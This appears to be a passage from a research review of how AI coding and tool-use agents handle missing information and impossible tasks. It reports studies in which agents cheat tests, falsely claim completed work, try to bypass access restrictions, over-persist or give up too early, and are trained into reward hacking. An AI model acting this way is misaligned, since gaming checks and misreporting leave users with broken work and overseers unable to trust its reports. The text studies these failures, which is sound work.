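BACE also received a running list of the remaining candidates, which GRPO had to work out for itself, so its advantage can't be attributed to better credit assignment alone. The method also didn't always keep the model asking. In one shorter run, the model asked in none of the ambiguous situations after the third round of training, in 84% after the fifth and in none again after the sixth. The true values of asking and answering hadn't changed, but the model's estimates of them had become nearly equal, so small changes were enough to reverse its decision.

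### Learning to use the answer

Asking a question raises a model's score only if the model can use the reply, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that a model can lack this ability at first. After supervised training, their model solved 15.3% of the mathematics problems when it made up the user's replies itself, but only 9.7% when a simulated user gave it genuine information. Such a model may score no better by asking than by guessing, so an outcome-only reward could train it to stop asking questions before it learns to use the answers.

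In Chen and colleagues' experiment with their full reward, the model that invented its own replies reached 20.8%, and the one that talked to the simulated user reached 32.7%. On coding tasks, the figures were 10.9% and 22.9%. In document editing, where the score measures similarity to a reference text, the user's replies made almost no difference (41.1 and 41.4). The value of the replies depends on the task, and a developer could make the same comparison before expecting a model to learn to ask.

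Better replies also led to more questions. When Chen and colleagues replaced their simulated user, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with GPT-4o-mini, accuracy rose from 32.7% to 34.0% and turns with the user rose from 1.80 to 2.27. When Li and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter simulated user in place of GPT-4o, their model asked for clarification on only 46.2% of ambiguous questions, down from 87.3%, despite the bonus for asking. In a check of eight cases, the small simulator's reply matched the user's meaning only once. When the model asked which expense the user meant, for example, the simulator named research and development instead of selling and administration. A 7-billion-parameter simulator got all eight right, and the model trained with it asked almost as often as the one trained with GPT-4o.

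Training with a helpful user can also teach a model to ask too much. Chen and colleagues tested their model on a separate set of questions that people had labelled as ambiguous or clear. It asked about 49.5% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 15.4% for GPT-4o, but it also failed to answer 29.5% of the clear ones directly, compared with 4.4% for GPT-4o. Its training requests were ambiguous by design, so it had little chance to learn when a question was unnecessary. In Khebour and Krishnaswamy's training, two thirds of the episodes needed no question, and each needless question reduced the reward by 0.1. None of their GRPO runs asked a needless question on the test set, although the one-item list made needless questions easy to avoid.

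## Tests of released agents on tasks with missing information

Outside researchers can test a released agent by removing a detail from its task, giving it somebody to ask, and counting its questions. They can also rule out some possible reasons for guessing by changing the instructions or the harness around the model, but they can't retrain it under a different reward.

### HiL-Bench

Trinh and colleagues built HiL-Bench from 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks. The software tasks come from SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of issues from large real codebases. In the database tasks, the agent writes a query to answer a question posed in plain English. Human annotators put three to five gaps in each task, for a total of 1,131. In 42% of the gaps, a necessary value is missing, as in a question about "quick pit stops" with no definition of quick. Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as one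 for countries in the Middle East. The other 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools that names southern ones.

HiL-Bench's annotators could not use a gap that an agent might fill by searching the files or trying a common default, such as three retries. The team also kept a task only if the reference models passed it at most 5% of the time without help, and at least one model passed it close to 90% of the time with every missing detail supplied. In the notation used earlier, p is near 0 and q is high. Asking therefore scores better than guessing on these tasks, even under an all-or-nothing test.

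The agent can ask questions through a tool that simulates a knowledgeable colleague. A language model compares each question with the list of gaps and returns the stored answer if the question targets one of them. Otherwise the tool replies "irrelevant question". It gives at most one answer to a question that covers two gaps and none to a very broad question, so it requires more precise questions than most colleagues would.

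The team measures the quality of the asking with a score called Ask-F1, which combines two fractions:

precision = relevant questions / all questions asked

recall = gaps resolved / all gaps in the task

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. An agent therefore can't score well by asking about everything.

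In the table below, success means that at least one of three attempts passed.

| Model | Tasks | Success, full information | Success, asking tool | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
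| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |

The drop in success overstates the agents' reluctance to ask, because an agent must resolve every gap to pass. If an agent has an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps, it has only a 14% chance of resolving all four in one attempt, and a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. The 36% figure is close to Opus 4.6's 39.3% on database tasks. Recall better measures how much the agents fail to find out.

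Low recall can come from asking irrelevant questions as well as from asking too few. Opus 4.6 asked 4.7 questions per software task, where there were 3.6 gaps on average, but only about a quarter of its questions were relevant. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about one question per database task, where there were four gaps on average. Of the two, only GPT-5.3-Codex behaved as one would expect of an agent that has learned not to ask.

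Agents discover most of the gaps only after they have started work. When Opus 4.6 had the description of a database task and the asking tool but couldn't inspect the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of what it needs, while one that explores first has to interrupt its work to ask.

Later models did better, but by different amounts. GPT-5.5 passed 32% of the software tasks with the asking tool, compared with 1% for GPT-5.4, and its recall on them was 55%. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 27% of all the tasks, compared with 24% for Opus 4.6.

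### Missing the gap, or noticing it and submitting anyway

Trinh and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed runs and checked samples of its work by hand. The GPT models mostly acted on false beliefs without noticing that information was missing. On database tasks, such beliefs accounted for 76–89% of their reasoning failures, and having a tool for asking questions hardly changed this. For example, GPT-5.4 had to find mentorship badges, but it silently dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for badges of any kind. An agent that doesn't notice missing information won't ask about it, however much its training rewarded questions.

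Opus 4.6 more often recognized that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. In some runs it explicitly reasoned that the task was impossible, then submitted an empty result. No other model described a task as impossible. Noticing the problem was not enough to make the agent ask about it or report it. An outcome-only reward could teach an agent to submit anyway, since only a submission can pass.

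However, the evidence for this contrast between models is thin. The headline figure is that 45% of Opus 4.6's "alignment" failures, in which an agent pursues the wrong goal or makes something up, were of this kind. That is only nine of 20 failures, all from runs in which the agent had no tool for asking questions. With the tool, the count was eight of 20 for Opus 4.6, 12 of 34 for GPT-5.3-Codex and 11 of 35 for Gemini. On software tasks, all the models sometimes submitted work despite evidence that it was wrong, and GPT-5.3-Codex resubmitted even after a prompt to reconsider.

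### Training a model to ask on HiL-Bench

Trinh and colleagues also used the benchmark to train the open model Qwen3 32B. The model received a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the attempt, it received an additional reward equal to the share of gaps it had asked about, such as 0.5 for two of four. It received no reward for completing the task.

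In a task with four gaps, a useful question adds 0.55 to the reward in total, including its contribution to the final share. Asking therefore raises the expected reward whenever the chance that the question addresses a new gap exceeds about 15%. The model responded to this strong incentive. Its precision and recall rose on held-out tasks, as did its success rate, although the reward didn't include success. Training on database tasks also improved the model's questions on software tasks, and vice versa.

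The trial shows that reinforcement learning can teach an agent to ask better questions, but the team did not train a second copy on task success alone, so we can't tell whether outcome-only training had suppressed them. Even if such a copy had learned nothing, the cause might have been a lack of training signal rather than suppression. A model that asks about each of the four gaps a tenth of the time would resolve all of them in only one attempt in 10,000. Nearly every group of attempts would then fail entirely, leaving GRPO no differences in reward to learn from.

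The choice of tasks may also explain some of the gains. The team used the whole benchmark, with 120 tasks for training and 30 for testing in each domain, and every task has at least three gaps. A model could do well by learning to expect gaps everywhere, and this habit would also transfer between databases and software. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve by itself. Confirming this would require testing the trained model on complete tasks, where it should ask no questions.

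### Vague and complete versions of the same issue

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on complete tasks as well as vague ones. The complete tasks were 500 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that human reviewers had judged sufficiently specified. GPT-4o wrote a shorter, vaguer version of each. The agent received one version or the other at random, and could question a simulated user who had the full text. When the instructions didn't mention asking, the agents almost never asked questions, even on severely underspecified issues.

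The team then tried three prompts. The neutral one told the agent it could ask if anything was unclear, and the strongest told it asking was critical to success. The table shows the share of vague issues on which each agent failed to ask in its first three turns, and the share of complete issues on which it asked needlessly.

| Model | Failed to ask, neutral prompt | Asked needlessly, neutral prompt | Failed to ask, strong prompt | Asked needlessly, strong prompt |
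|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |

With the strong prompt, Sonnet 4 asked about many more of the vague issues and slightly fewer of the complete ones, so it must have been able to tell them apart better than its behavior under the neutral prompt suggested. Llama asked about nearly every issue, vague or complete, so the strong prompt didn't help it identify which ones needed a question.

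Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions under any of the three prompts, although it was able to. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required every agent to ask in a separate experiment, Qwen posed about six questions per issue and obtained more information than any other model. They suspect that its training explains why it didn't ask under the three prompts, which is plausible, but they didn't vary the training. Sonnet 4 solves about as many SWE-bench issues as Qwen and asks far more readily, so a model can become good at passing these tests and still ask questions.

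Qwen may also have needed the answers less than it seems, because the issues come from public projects and the team found that it sometimes filled in missing details correctly from memory. Its guesses may therefore have passed more often than they would on a private codebase. Trinh and colleagues chose SWE-Bench Pro for their software tasks because leading models have memorized many SWE-bench Verified problems.

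Guessing does work on many of these tasks. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed different kinds of information from the same collection and ran an agent on 700 of the resulting tasks without letting it ask questions. Its success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%, so it kept more than half of its successes. On HiL-Bench, it would lose almost all of them. If underspecified tasks in real training sets resemble these 700, an outcome-only reward will often reinforce guessing.

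The same researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write questions, which a simulated user answered before a separate agent began coding. The agent succeeded on 36.8% of tasks with an average of three questions, about the same as when GPT-5 wrote an average of 5.1 questions. The reward favored questions that a user could plausibly answer and that covered details that tend to affect success. Because the system always asks before it starts, the result concerns what to ask, not whether to ask. The same is true of *SWE-Clar* (2026), which puts GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and other recent models through a clarification phase before they write new software.

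### The same model in a different harness

Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on underspecified versions of SWE-bench Verified issues. As a single agent that could ask questions, it resolved 61.2% of them. When the harness separated looking for missing information from writing code, the system resolved 69.4% without any retraining of the model. It also asked fewer questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones. How well a model detects gaps therefore depends on more than its weights. While writing code, a model may overlook a missing detail that it would find if looking for gaps were its only job.

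*HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on HiL-Bench tasks in harnesses that programmers use, including OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7. Both have a built-in tool for asking the user, but the agents seldom used it. In some cases the harness strongly discouraged or prevented questions once the agent had moved from planning to implementation. With default settings, Codex passed 7% of the tasks and Claude Code 3%.

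The team then added written guidance on when and how to ask, stronger instructions, and a separate asking tool like the one in HiL-Bench. Codex's success rate rose to 53% and Claude Code's to 15%. Codex did best when the team told it that it "MUST ask" or it would fail the task, and forbade it to infer answers from the code. It went from asking 0.5 questions per attempt to 4.7. With the same instructions, Claude Code reached only 12% and asked 0.9 more questions per attempt. Claude Code seemed to depend more on whether it was allowed to infer answers from existing code. When the team removed that permission, its success rate rose by a relative 22%.

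Results from the original benchmark also suggest that the harness matters a great deal. In SWE-Agent, a research harness, with the HiL-Bench asking tool, GPT-5.5 passed 29% of the tasks and Opus 4.7 passed 27%. Both did far worse in their developers' own products with default settings. The comparison is rough because *HiL-Dynamics* doesn't specify how its tasks were divided between databases and software, but a difference in tasks is unlikely to explain all of Opus 4.7's fall from 27% to 3%.

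The improved instructions told agents that they would fail unless they asked. This is good advice on HiL-Bench, where every task has gaps, but ordinary users can't assume that theirs do. On complete tasks, the same instruction might produce many needless questions, as the strong prompt did with Llama. Even with the best instructions the team found, every agent did much worse than it did with full information.

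### Competing explanations

Outcome-only rewards are one of several possible reasons why agents ask too little. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate about another in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*. Developers often train assistants on the judgments of people who compare possible replies. These raters usually see only the next reply, so they may prefer a complete answer based on an assumption to a question whose benefit comes later. For example, if a user asked about football without saying which kind, the assistant would assume one and answer.

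They tested a remedy. For each question the model might ask, a simulated user replied, the model answered, and the label depended on whether that final answer was the one the user wanted. Compared with labels based on the model's first reply, these labels raised the scores of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters by 4–5% on a measure of how well their answers covered what different users meant. The models also became about 3% more accurate in judging when a question was necessary. All the labels came from simulated users and existing answer sets, so the experiment doesn't measure how human raters treat questions, or how much their preferences affect released models.

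In both the rater explanation and the argument about outcome-only rewards, the agent's question is scored before anyone has answered it. The remedy in both cases is to let the conversation continue and score the result.

The explanations do make different predictions:

- If raters are responsible, a model should already ask too little after training on human preferences, before any reinforcement learning on tests.
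- If agents fail to detect gaps, encouraging them to ask should add needless questions about as fast as useful ones.
- If harness instructions are responsible, the same model should ask much more once the instructions change.
- If outcome-only rewards are responsible, a model that can detect gaps and ask good questions should still guess by default, and should do so more after reinforcement learning on tests than before it.

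Failure to detect gaps explains Llama's behavior well, and much of what the GPT models did on HiL-Bench. It can't explain Sonnet 4's behavior, which became more selective when encouraged. Harness instructions account for a large part of the low scores of Codex and Claude Code, since success rose severalfold with the same weights. But the instructions can't explain everything, because GPT-5.3-Codex resolved only 14% of the gaps in database tasks in a harness with a tool for asking, and Qwen 3 Coder ignored three different invitations to ask.

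Qwen's behavior most closely matches what an outcome-only reward would be expected to produce, since it asks useful questions when forced to and otherwise asks none. Raters who prefer immediate answers could produce the same behavior. The tests can't distinguish these explanations because both concern training, and the researchers saw only the finished models. There is some evidence that the problem starts before training on tasks, since Khebour and Krishnaswamy's instruction-tuned model already didn't ask about most ambiguous references. A more direct test would count questions at each stage of an open model's training, as Kirichenko and colleagues did for abstention with Tülu 3.

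Comparing successive releases gives only weak evidence about the effect of outcome-only rewards. Across all HiL-Bench tasks, recall rose from 18% for GPT-5.3-Codex to 25% for GPT-5.4 and 53% for GPT-5.5. If outcome-only training steadily made models less likely to ask, and each release had more of it, recall should have fallen. But OpenAI may also have trained the later models to ask, or they may be better at noticing missing information, so the rise doesn't rule out that outcome-only rewards discourage asking.

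*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode underspecified instructions for running servers and other live systems, in 69 families of tasks based on real incidents. The researchers varied how clearly each instruction identified its target and how much damage an error could do. Ambiguity about the target was the main reason agents acted on the wrong one, while cues about possible damage had only a weak effect. Outcome-only rewards could explain that weak effect, because they give harmless and disastrous failures the same score of 0. The agents may also have failed to notice the ambiguity, and an agent that is sure of its target has no reason to consider what would happen if it were wrong.

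## Tests of released agents on tasks they cannot finish

An agent can know exactly what the user wants and still be unable to deliver it because a folder is locked, a package is missing or the tests are wrong. It can then stop and say so, keep trying, cheat to pass the tests, or falsely report success. Researchers have tested released agents for all of these behaviours, and a model prone to one is not necessarily prone to the others.

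### Repair tasks with a fault in the environment

The locked-folder example comes from *Knowing When to Stop*, in which Chen and colleagues built a benchmark, ImpasseBench, from 102 bug-fixing tasks in ten Python projects. Each task is solvable until the team introduces one of twelve faults. Six are persistent barriers that only somebody outside the sandbox can remove, such as a read-only disk or source files that belong to the administrator. Three prevent the agent from running the tests but may let it edit the code, and two go away after one or two failures. In the last, the reported bug has already been fixed.

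The benchmark marks the step in each run at which the agent has seen enough to know what kind of fault it faces. For each fault, the team wrote a card listing the evidence required, and a program compares the card with the agent's commands and their output. If the source files belong to the administrator, the agent must have had an edit refused and must also have either seen who owns the files or been refused a change of permissions. If the connection to the sandbox fails, the card requires three failures in a row, because the temporary version of that fault clears after two. The mark shows that the agent had received the evidence but doesn't prove that the model had understood it.

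Eight models each had 80 steps per task. They could run commands, edit files and end the run by filling in a completion form, which has a field for whether the work was verified. An agent that couldn't test its patch could therefore stop, mark the work as unverified and explain why. The models attempted the tasks once with only these tools and once with the escalation tool added, along with instructions to use it for infrastructure problems they couldn't solve. This produced 19,371 runs.

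### Carrying on after the evidence is in

With the basic tools, agents facing a persistent barrier saw sufficient evidence in 98.6% of runs, after about 7.5 steps on average. They then made 38.9 more tool calls on average, and 34.0% of runs continued until the steps ran out. These results varied widely between models. In the table, every column except the first covers persistent barriers only.

| Model | Tasks solved with no fault | Calls after sufficient evidence, basic tools | Marked unverified, basic tools | Ran out of steps, basic tools | Ran out of steps, with escalation tool |
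|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72% | 11.1 | 77% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 71% | 10.5 | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 56.2 | 50% | 41% | <1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66% | 59.5 | 29% | 49% | 12% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60% | 66.0 | 3% | 90% | 26% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 57% | 67.9 | 6% | 87% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 51% | 21.9 | 66% | <1% | <1% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 43% | 14.6 | 97% | <1% | 0% |

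Four models account for almost all the runs that used up their steps, and they persisted in different ways. When the sandbox connection failed early, 79% of Kimi's later calls were exact repeats of calls it had already made since the evidence became sufficient. Only 6% of Haiku's later calls were repeats of this kind, so it was mostly trying something new.

Over-persistence did not rise or fall with coding ability. The two GPT models solved the most tasks when nothing was broken and Qwen3-Coder 30B solved the fewest, yet all three nearly always stopped on their own. Overall, 51.1% of the runs with a persistent barrier ended with the work marked as unverified. The Qwen results are surprising because the Qwen 3 Coder model that Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested never asked a question unless they forced it to. Apparently, models from a family that rarely asks questions can still stop when they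 cannot finish a task.

Over-persistence also occurs outside software repair. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) made tool-use tasks infeasible by removing a critical tool, and even the best model carried on with 23.5% of them. Continuing often used two to five times as many tokens as stopping early. But agents are sometimes right to persist with a task that looks hopeless, since every model completed some of the supposedly infeasible tasks, from 223 for GPT-5.5 to 678 for a small Qwen model.

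### A way to hand the task over

Under persistent barriers, the escalation tool and its instructions reduced the share of runs that used up their steps from 34.0% to 6.7%, and calls after sufficient evidence from 38.9 to 17.5. The evidence still took about 7.5 steps to appear, so the agents acted on the fault sooner but did not diagnose it any faster.

Kimi and Haiku changed their behavior most. Qwen3-Coder 30B filed a ticket in only 20% of its runs and otherwise behaved much as before. Escalation also depended on the type of fault. Agents escalated in only two of 264 runs when a necessary package was missing and they couldn't install it. They may have seen a missing package as something to replace or work around, as programmers often do.

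Some blocked agents also tried to bypass access restrictions or interfere with the tests. Chen and colleagues counted these requests as unsafe whether or not they succeeded. The share of runs with an unsafe request after sufficient evidence fell from 3.89% to 0.68% with the escalation tool. With the basic tools, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest rate, at 18%. Haiku ran out of steps far more often but had a rate under 1%, so long, fruitless runs don't necessarily lead to unsafe requests.

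Under persistent barriers, every unsafe request that the team detected came after the agent had sufficient evidence. This is partly to be expected, because the evidence usually appeared in the first tenth of the step budget, leaving most opportunities for unsafe requests afterwards. The fall in unsafe requests with the escalation tool may also partly reflect shorter runs, which leave fewer opportunities, rather than better choices at each step.

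With the tool, agents sometimes gave up too early when the fault was temporary. In ten of 816 runs where the sandbox would have recovered after two failed calls, the agent handed over the task without having written any code. Nine of these runs were Terra's, and its success rate on tasks with temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. In all ten runs, the first call to fail was an edit. Terra and Kimi kept going in 14 similar runs and produced a working fix in eight of them. Across all eight models, the success rate fell by about one percentage point or less for each temporary fault, which could be due to chance.

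In a further experiment, the agent could continue after it escalated. The team ran Qwen3-Coder 30B on 102 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with five of the persistent barriers, and a script removed the barrier whenever the agent escalated. No run passed the tests before its barrier was removed, but about half of the runs that escalated passed afterwards. In the earlier notation, p was 0 and q was about 0.5, so even an all-or-nothing reward would strongly favour escalation in this environment.

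Qwen still escalated in only 16.3% of the runs. The team then added a monitor that collected the error messages the agent had already received and reminded it to consider what work was still possible. Escalations rose to 42.5%, and the share of runs that ended with a working fix rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. This suggests that Qwen often failed to put together the evidence it already had, which is a different problem from recognizing that it is stuck and continuing anyway.

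### Is training for completion responsible?

Chen and colleagues blame over-persistence on training agents to complete tasks, but their experiment didn't vary the training. With its weights unchanged, Haiku ran out of steps in 90% of runs under one set of tools and instructions and 26% under another. Training may have given Haiku a tendency to persist, but how often it persisted depended heavily on the options it had and what it was told about them.

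The experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the instructions, since the team always added them together. The instructions may have mattered more than the tool. An agent with the basic tools could already report honestly that it was stopping, but only on a form meant for completed work. In the new instructions, the team told it that handing over the task was an acceptable result. Without being told this, an agent might keep trying, as a conscientious contractor might.

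Training for completion alone also doesn't easily explain the differences between models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra are good at completing tasks and never ran out of steps. Their developer may have used a different reward, included impossible tasks or trained the models to stop in some other way, but these tests can't show which.

One result fits the training explanation better. When the reported bug had already been fixed, the right response was to say so and leave the code alone. Agents did this in only 10.7% of runs with the basic tools and 11.5% with the escalation tool. If every training task contains a real bug, an attempt that changes nothing always fails, so an agent could learn to always change something. The agents might also have trusted the user's report. A developer could test the training explanation by including already-fixed bugs in one training run and leaving them out of another.

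### Tests that contradict the specification

Sometimes an agent can't both do what the user asked and pass the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates this conflict by altering the tests in two coding benchmarks. In a simple example, the specification asks for a function that recognises prime numbers, but a test requires the function to return "not prime" for 7. "One-off" tasks change the expected result of one test, as in this example. "Conflicting" tasks keep the original test and add a second that requires a different result for the same input.

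The team instructed the agent not to modify the tests and, if a test conflicted with the specification, to stop rather than adapt its code to pass. Any pass therefore meant that the agent had broken the specification or tampered with the tests. The team used 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems that each require only one function. They made both kinds of altered test for each task.

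GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. On the conflicting tasks, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. The rates were much lower on LiveCodeBench, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off tasks. Agents were also more likely to exploit the tests when the original task was easy, so cheating does not happen only after a long struggle.

The wording of the instructions had a large effect on pass rates. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 passed 92% with looser instructions and 1% with the strict ones described above. o3 passed over 85% with the looser instructions and 33% with the strict ones. The loosest version told the agent both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, which was impossible, so some of those passes reflect a contradictory request. But the rates were also above 85% with a version that mentioned only the specification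 and forbade changes to the tests.

Letting agents end the run by flagging the task for a human also helped some models here. GPT-5's pass rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Opus 4.1's changed much less. Without this option, the harness reported which tests had failed after each submission and required the agent to continue for a fixed number of turns, so an agent that followed the instruction to stop would be sent back to work. The rates without the option partly measure how agents respond to that pressure, much as the ImpasseBench results depend on whether handing the task over counts as a way to finish.

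The agents could also read and edit the tests. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, passes on the impossible tasks fell almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. The Rufus-Air training loop hides its tests too, but it could still encourage an agent to guess a date format. A developer can therefore do much to stop agents from exploiting tests without giving them more reason to ask questions.

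These models date from 2025. *CheatBench* (2026), which covers mathematical research, office work, coding and other tasks, concludes that current frontier models still have a strong tendency to cheat.

### False reports about feasible work

Agents can falsely claim to have finished a task even when the task is possible and there is no test to exploit. Smyth and colleagues asked 12 recent models to review sets of files, such as a software team's backlog or the code for a billing service. Nothing was broken, and each model could handle the text of all the files at once. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread.

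The prompt asked the agent to report how it scoped its review, but in 52.8% of the incomplete reviews the agent explicitly claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. The team had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. The test was lenient about completeness, since it counted a file as opened even if the agent read only one distinctive line.

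An agent that meets a barrier can give a false report without first persisting too long. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models questions about a file and disabled every tool that could read it. The share of answers that failed to report the problem ranged from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-k2, as judged by a language model. These agents answered as if they had read the file, without prolonged attempts to open it. Strict answer formats made this more common, perhaps because an agent that must pick one of four options has nowhere to say that the file wouldn't open.

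*AgentDecept* (2026), which tests agents under pressure, describes a plainer case. Gemini 3.1 Pro was supposed to clean up a mailbox but used up its query quota. It deleted no threads, yet reported deleting all the eligible ones.

ImpasseBench gives little evidence of how common such claims are. Chen and colleagues write that agents claim success the record doesn't support, but they determined whether the claim was justified in only 54 of the 5,674 cases in which an agent said it had verified its work. They found 37 claims justified and 17 false. With the basic tools, at most about 15% of the runs with a persistent barrier could have ended in such a claim, since in the others the agent either marked its work unverified or ran out of steps. Some of those claims may be true, because an agent can sometimes test its fix in a separate copy of the code.

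### A different flaw behind each behaviour

An outcome-only reward could encourage agents to persist too long even if its tests were perfect, because another attempt sometimes passes. Adding a simulated administrator who repairs the environment would help, as would giving agents credit for handing over a task when that is justified.

Training a model on tests that accept bad work can teach it to exploit tests. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained the open model gpt-oss-20b in coding environments with exploitable checks, and its pass rate on the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks rose from 3% to 38%. Versions of the model that they had first trained never to game an evaluation also learned to do it. The team chose the environments for their flaws, so the result doesn't show how many developers use flawed checks.

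An agent gains from a false report only when the report affects its score, and *DecepEval* (2026) created such an incentive through instructions instead of training. In one case, the instructions urged the agent to report progress on code it hadn't changed and warned that an honest report would bring an immediate penalty in its evaluation. The agent gave a deceptive account, but with neutral instructions it truthfully reported that it had not delivered the work. Deception was more common under such pressure in all three types of task. Smyth and colleagues made no such threat to the file-reviewing agents they tested, but most of the agents' incomplete reviews were still misleading, so misleading reports don't require an explicit penalty for honesty.

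Agents that exploit a test sometimes admit it. In *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), three newer Claude models admitted all 55 exploits in the sample when asked for a final report.

An agent can also pass its tests honestly and still make a false claim. Overstated success made up 69.3% of the unfaithful claims that Yang and colleagues classified. In one session, the agent merged changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done". But it had pushed the work to a branch in the main repository, while the user's pull request tracked a different branch in a contributor's copy of the repository. Under a reward based on those tests, the attempt would have received full marks whether or not the agent said where it had pushed the code.

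## What developers report from training and use

Developers publish few details of the rewards they use to train their released agents. OpenAI (2025) describes the training of o3 and o4-mini as "large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought", the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. In the GPT-5.5 system card, a safety report published with the model, OpenAI writes that reinforcement learning teaches its models to think before they respond. Neither description includes the reward, so outsiders can't tell from them whether guessing scored higher than asking.

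Cursor, which makes a code editor with an agent called Composer, gave more detail about Composer 2.5 in May 2026. For some training tasks, an agent deletes a feature from a working codebase and leaves the rest functional. Composer must then write the feature again, and the codebase's tests supply the reward. So at least part of this commercial agent's training closely resembles the loop at Amazon.

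In one case, Composer found a leftover cache from a Python type checker, worked out its file format and recovered a deleted function's signature (its name and the inputs it takes). The signature is a detail much like the date format, because a version with different inputs will fail if the tests call the function in its original form. Composer neither guessed the signature nor asked for it. Cursor treats the recovery as reward hacking, or earning the reward in a way the developer didn't intend, but a user who had lost the function by accident might be grateful for the same help.

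Released models also learn from rewards that don't depend on finishing a task. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored GPT-5's replies for sycophancy during training and used the scores as a reward signal. It also rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't do what the user had asked.

### Rewarding a model for admitting failure

OpenAI suggests that reinforcement learning might lead models to falsely claim they have completed a task. A model may learn to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders, even when its own reasoning shows doubt, because attempts that succeed this way earn a high reward. OpenAI also reports that o3 sometimes claimed to have taken actions or completed tasks when it hadn't, but it doesn't trace this behavior to a particular reward.

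To discourage such claims, OpenAI trained GPT-5's reasoning model on tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some were coding tasks that were too large for the model or needed a network connection or hardware it didn't have. For questions that required a tool such as a web browser, OpenAI disabled the tool or made it return error codes. It also removed essential content from users' requests, such as the image a question was about.

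| Test | Measure | o3 | GPT-5 reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | Deceptive responses | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | Deceptive responses | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | Deceptive responses | 87% | 9% |
| AbstentionBench | Abstained when it should have | 44% | 53% |

GPT-5 still gave a deceptive response on about one in six of the coding tasks. The biggest improvement was on tasks with missing images, which OpenAI also gives as an example of its training tasks. Deceptive responses there fell by 90%. On AbstentionBench, whose questions come from many outside datasets, failures to abstain fell by only about a sixth, from 56% to 47%. This suggests that the training worked, but mostly on situations like the ones the model had practised. But OpenAI doesn't report a version of GPT-5 trained without these tasks, and GPT-5 probably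 differs from o3 in many other ways, so the table can't show how much of the improvement came from the reward.

The model also still rarely abstained when it didn't know a fact. On SimpleQA's short questions, without web access, it got 55% right and 40% wrong, so it abstained on about 5%. By the same calculation, o3 abstained on none, while the smaller GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on about half. Unless OpenAI trained the mini model differently, training that makes one model in the family abstain when it doesn't know the answer evidently doesn't do the same for every model.

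OpenAI rewarded GPT-5 for admitting failure rather than for asking for what was missing. A reply such as "There's no image attached" would presumably earn the reward, but OpenAI's description of these tasks doesn't include anyone who would then send the image. Like the models in the abstention experiments, GPT-5 could learn to notice that information was missing without learning how useful it would be to get it.

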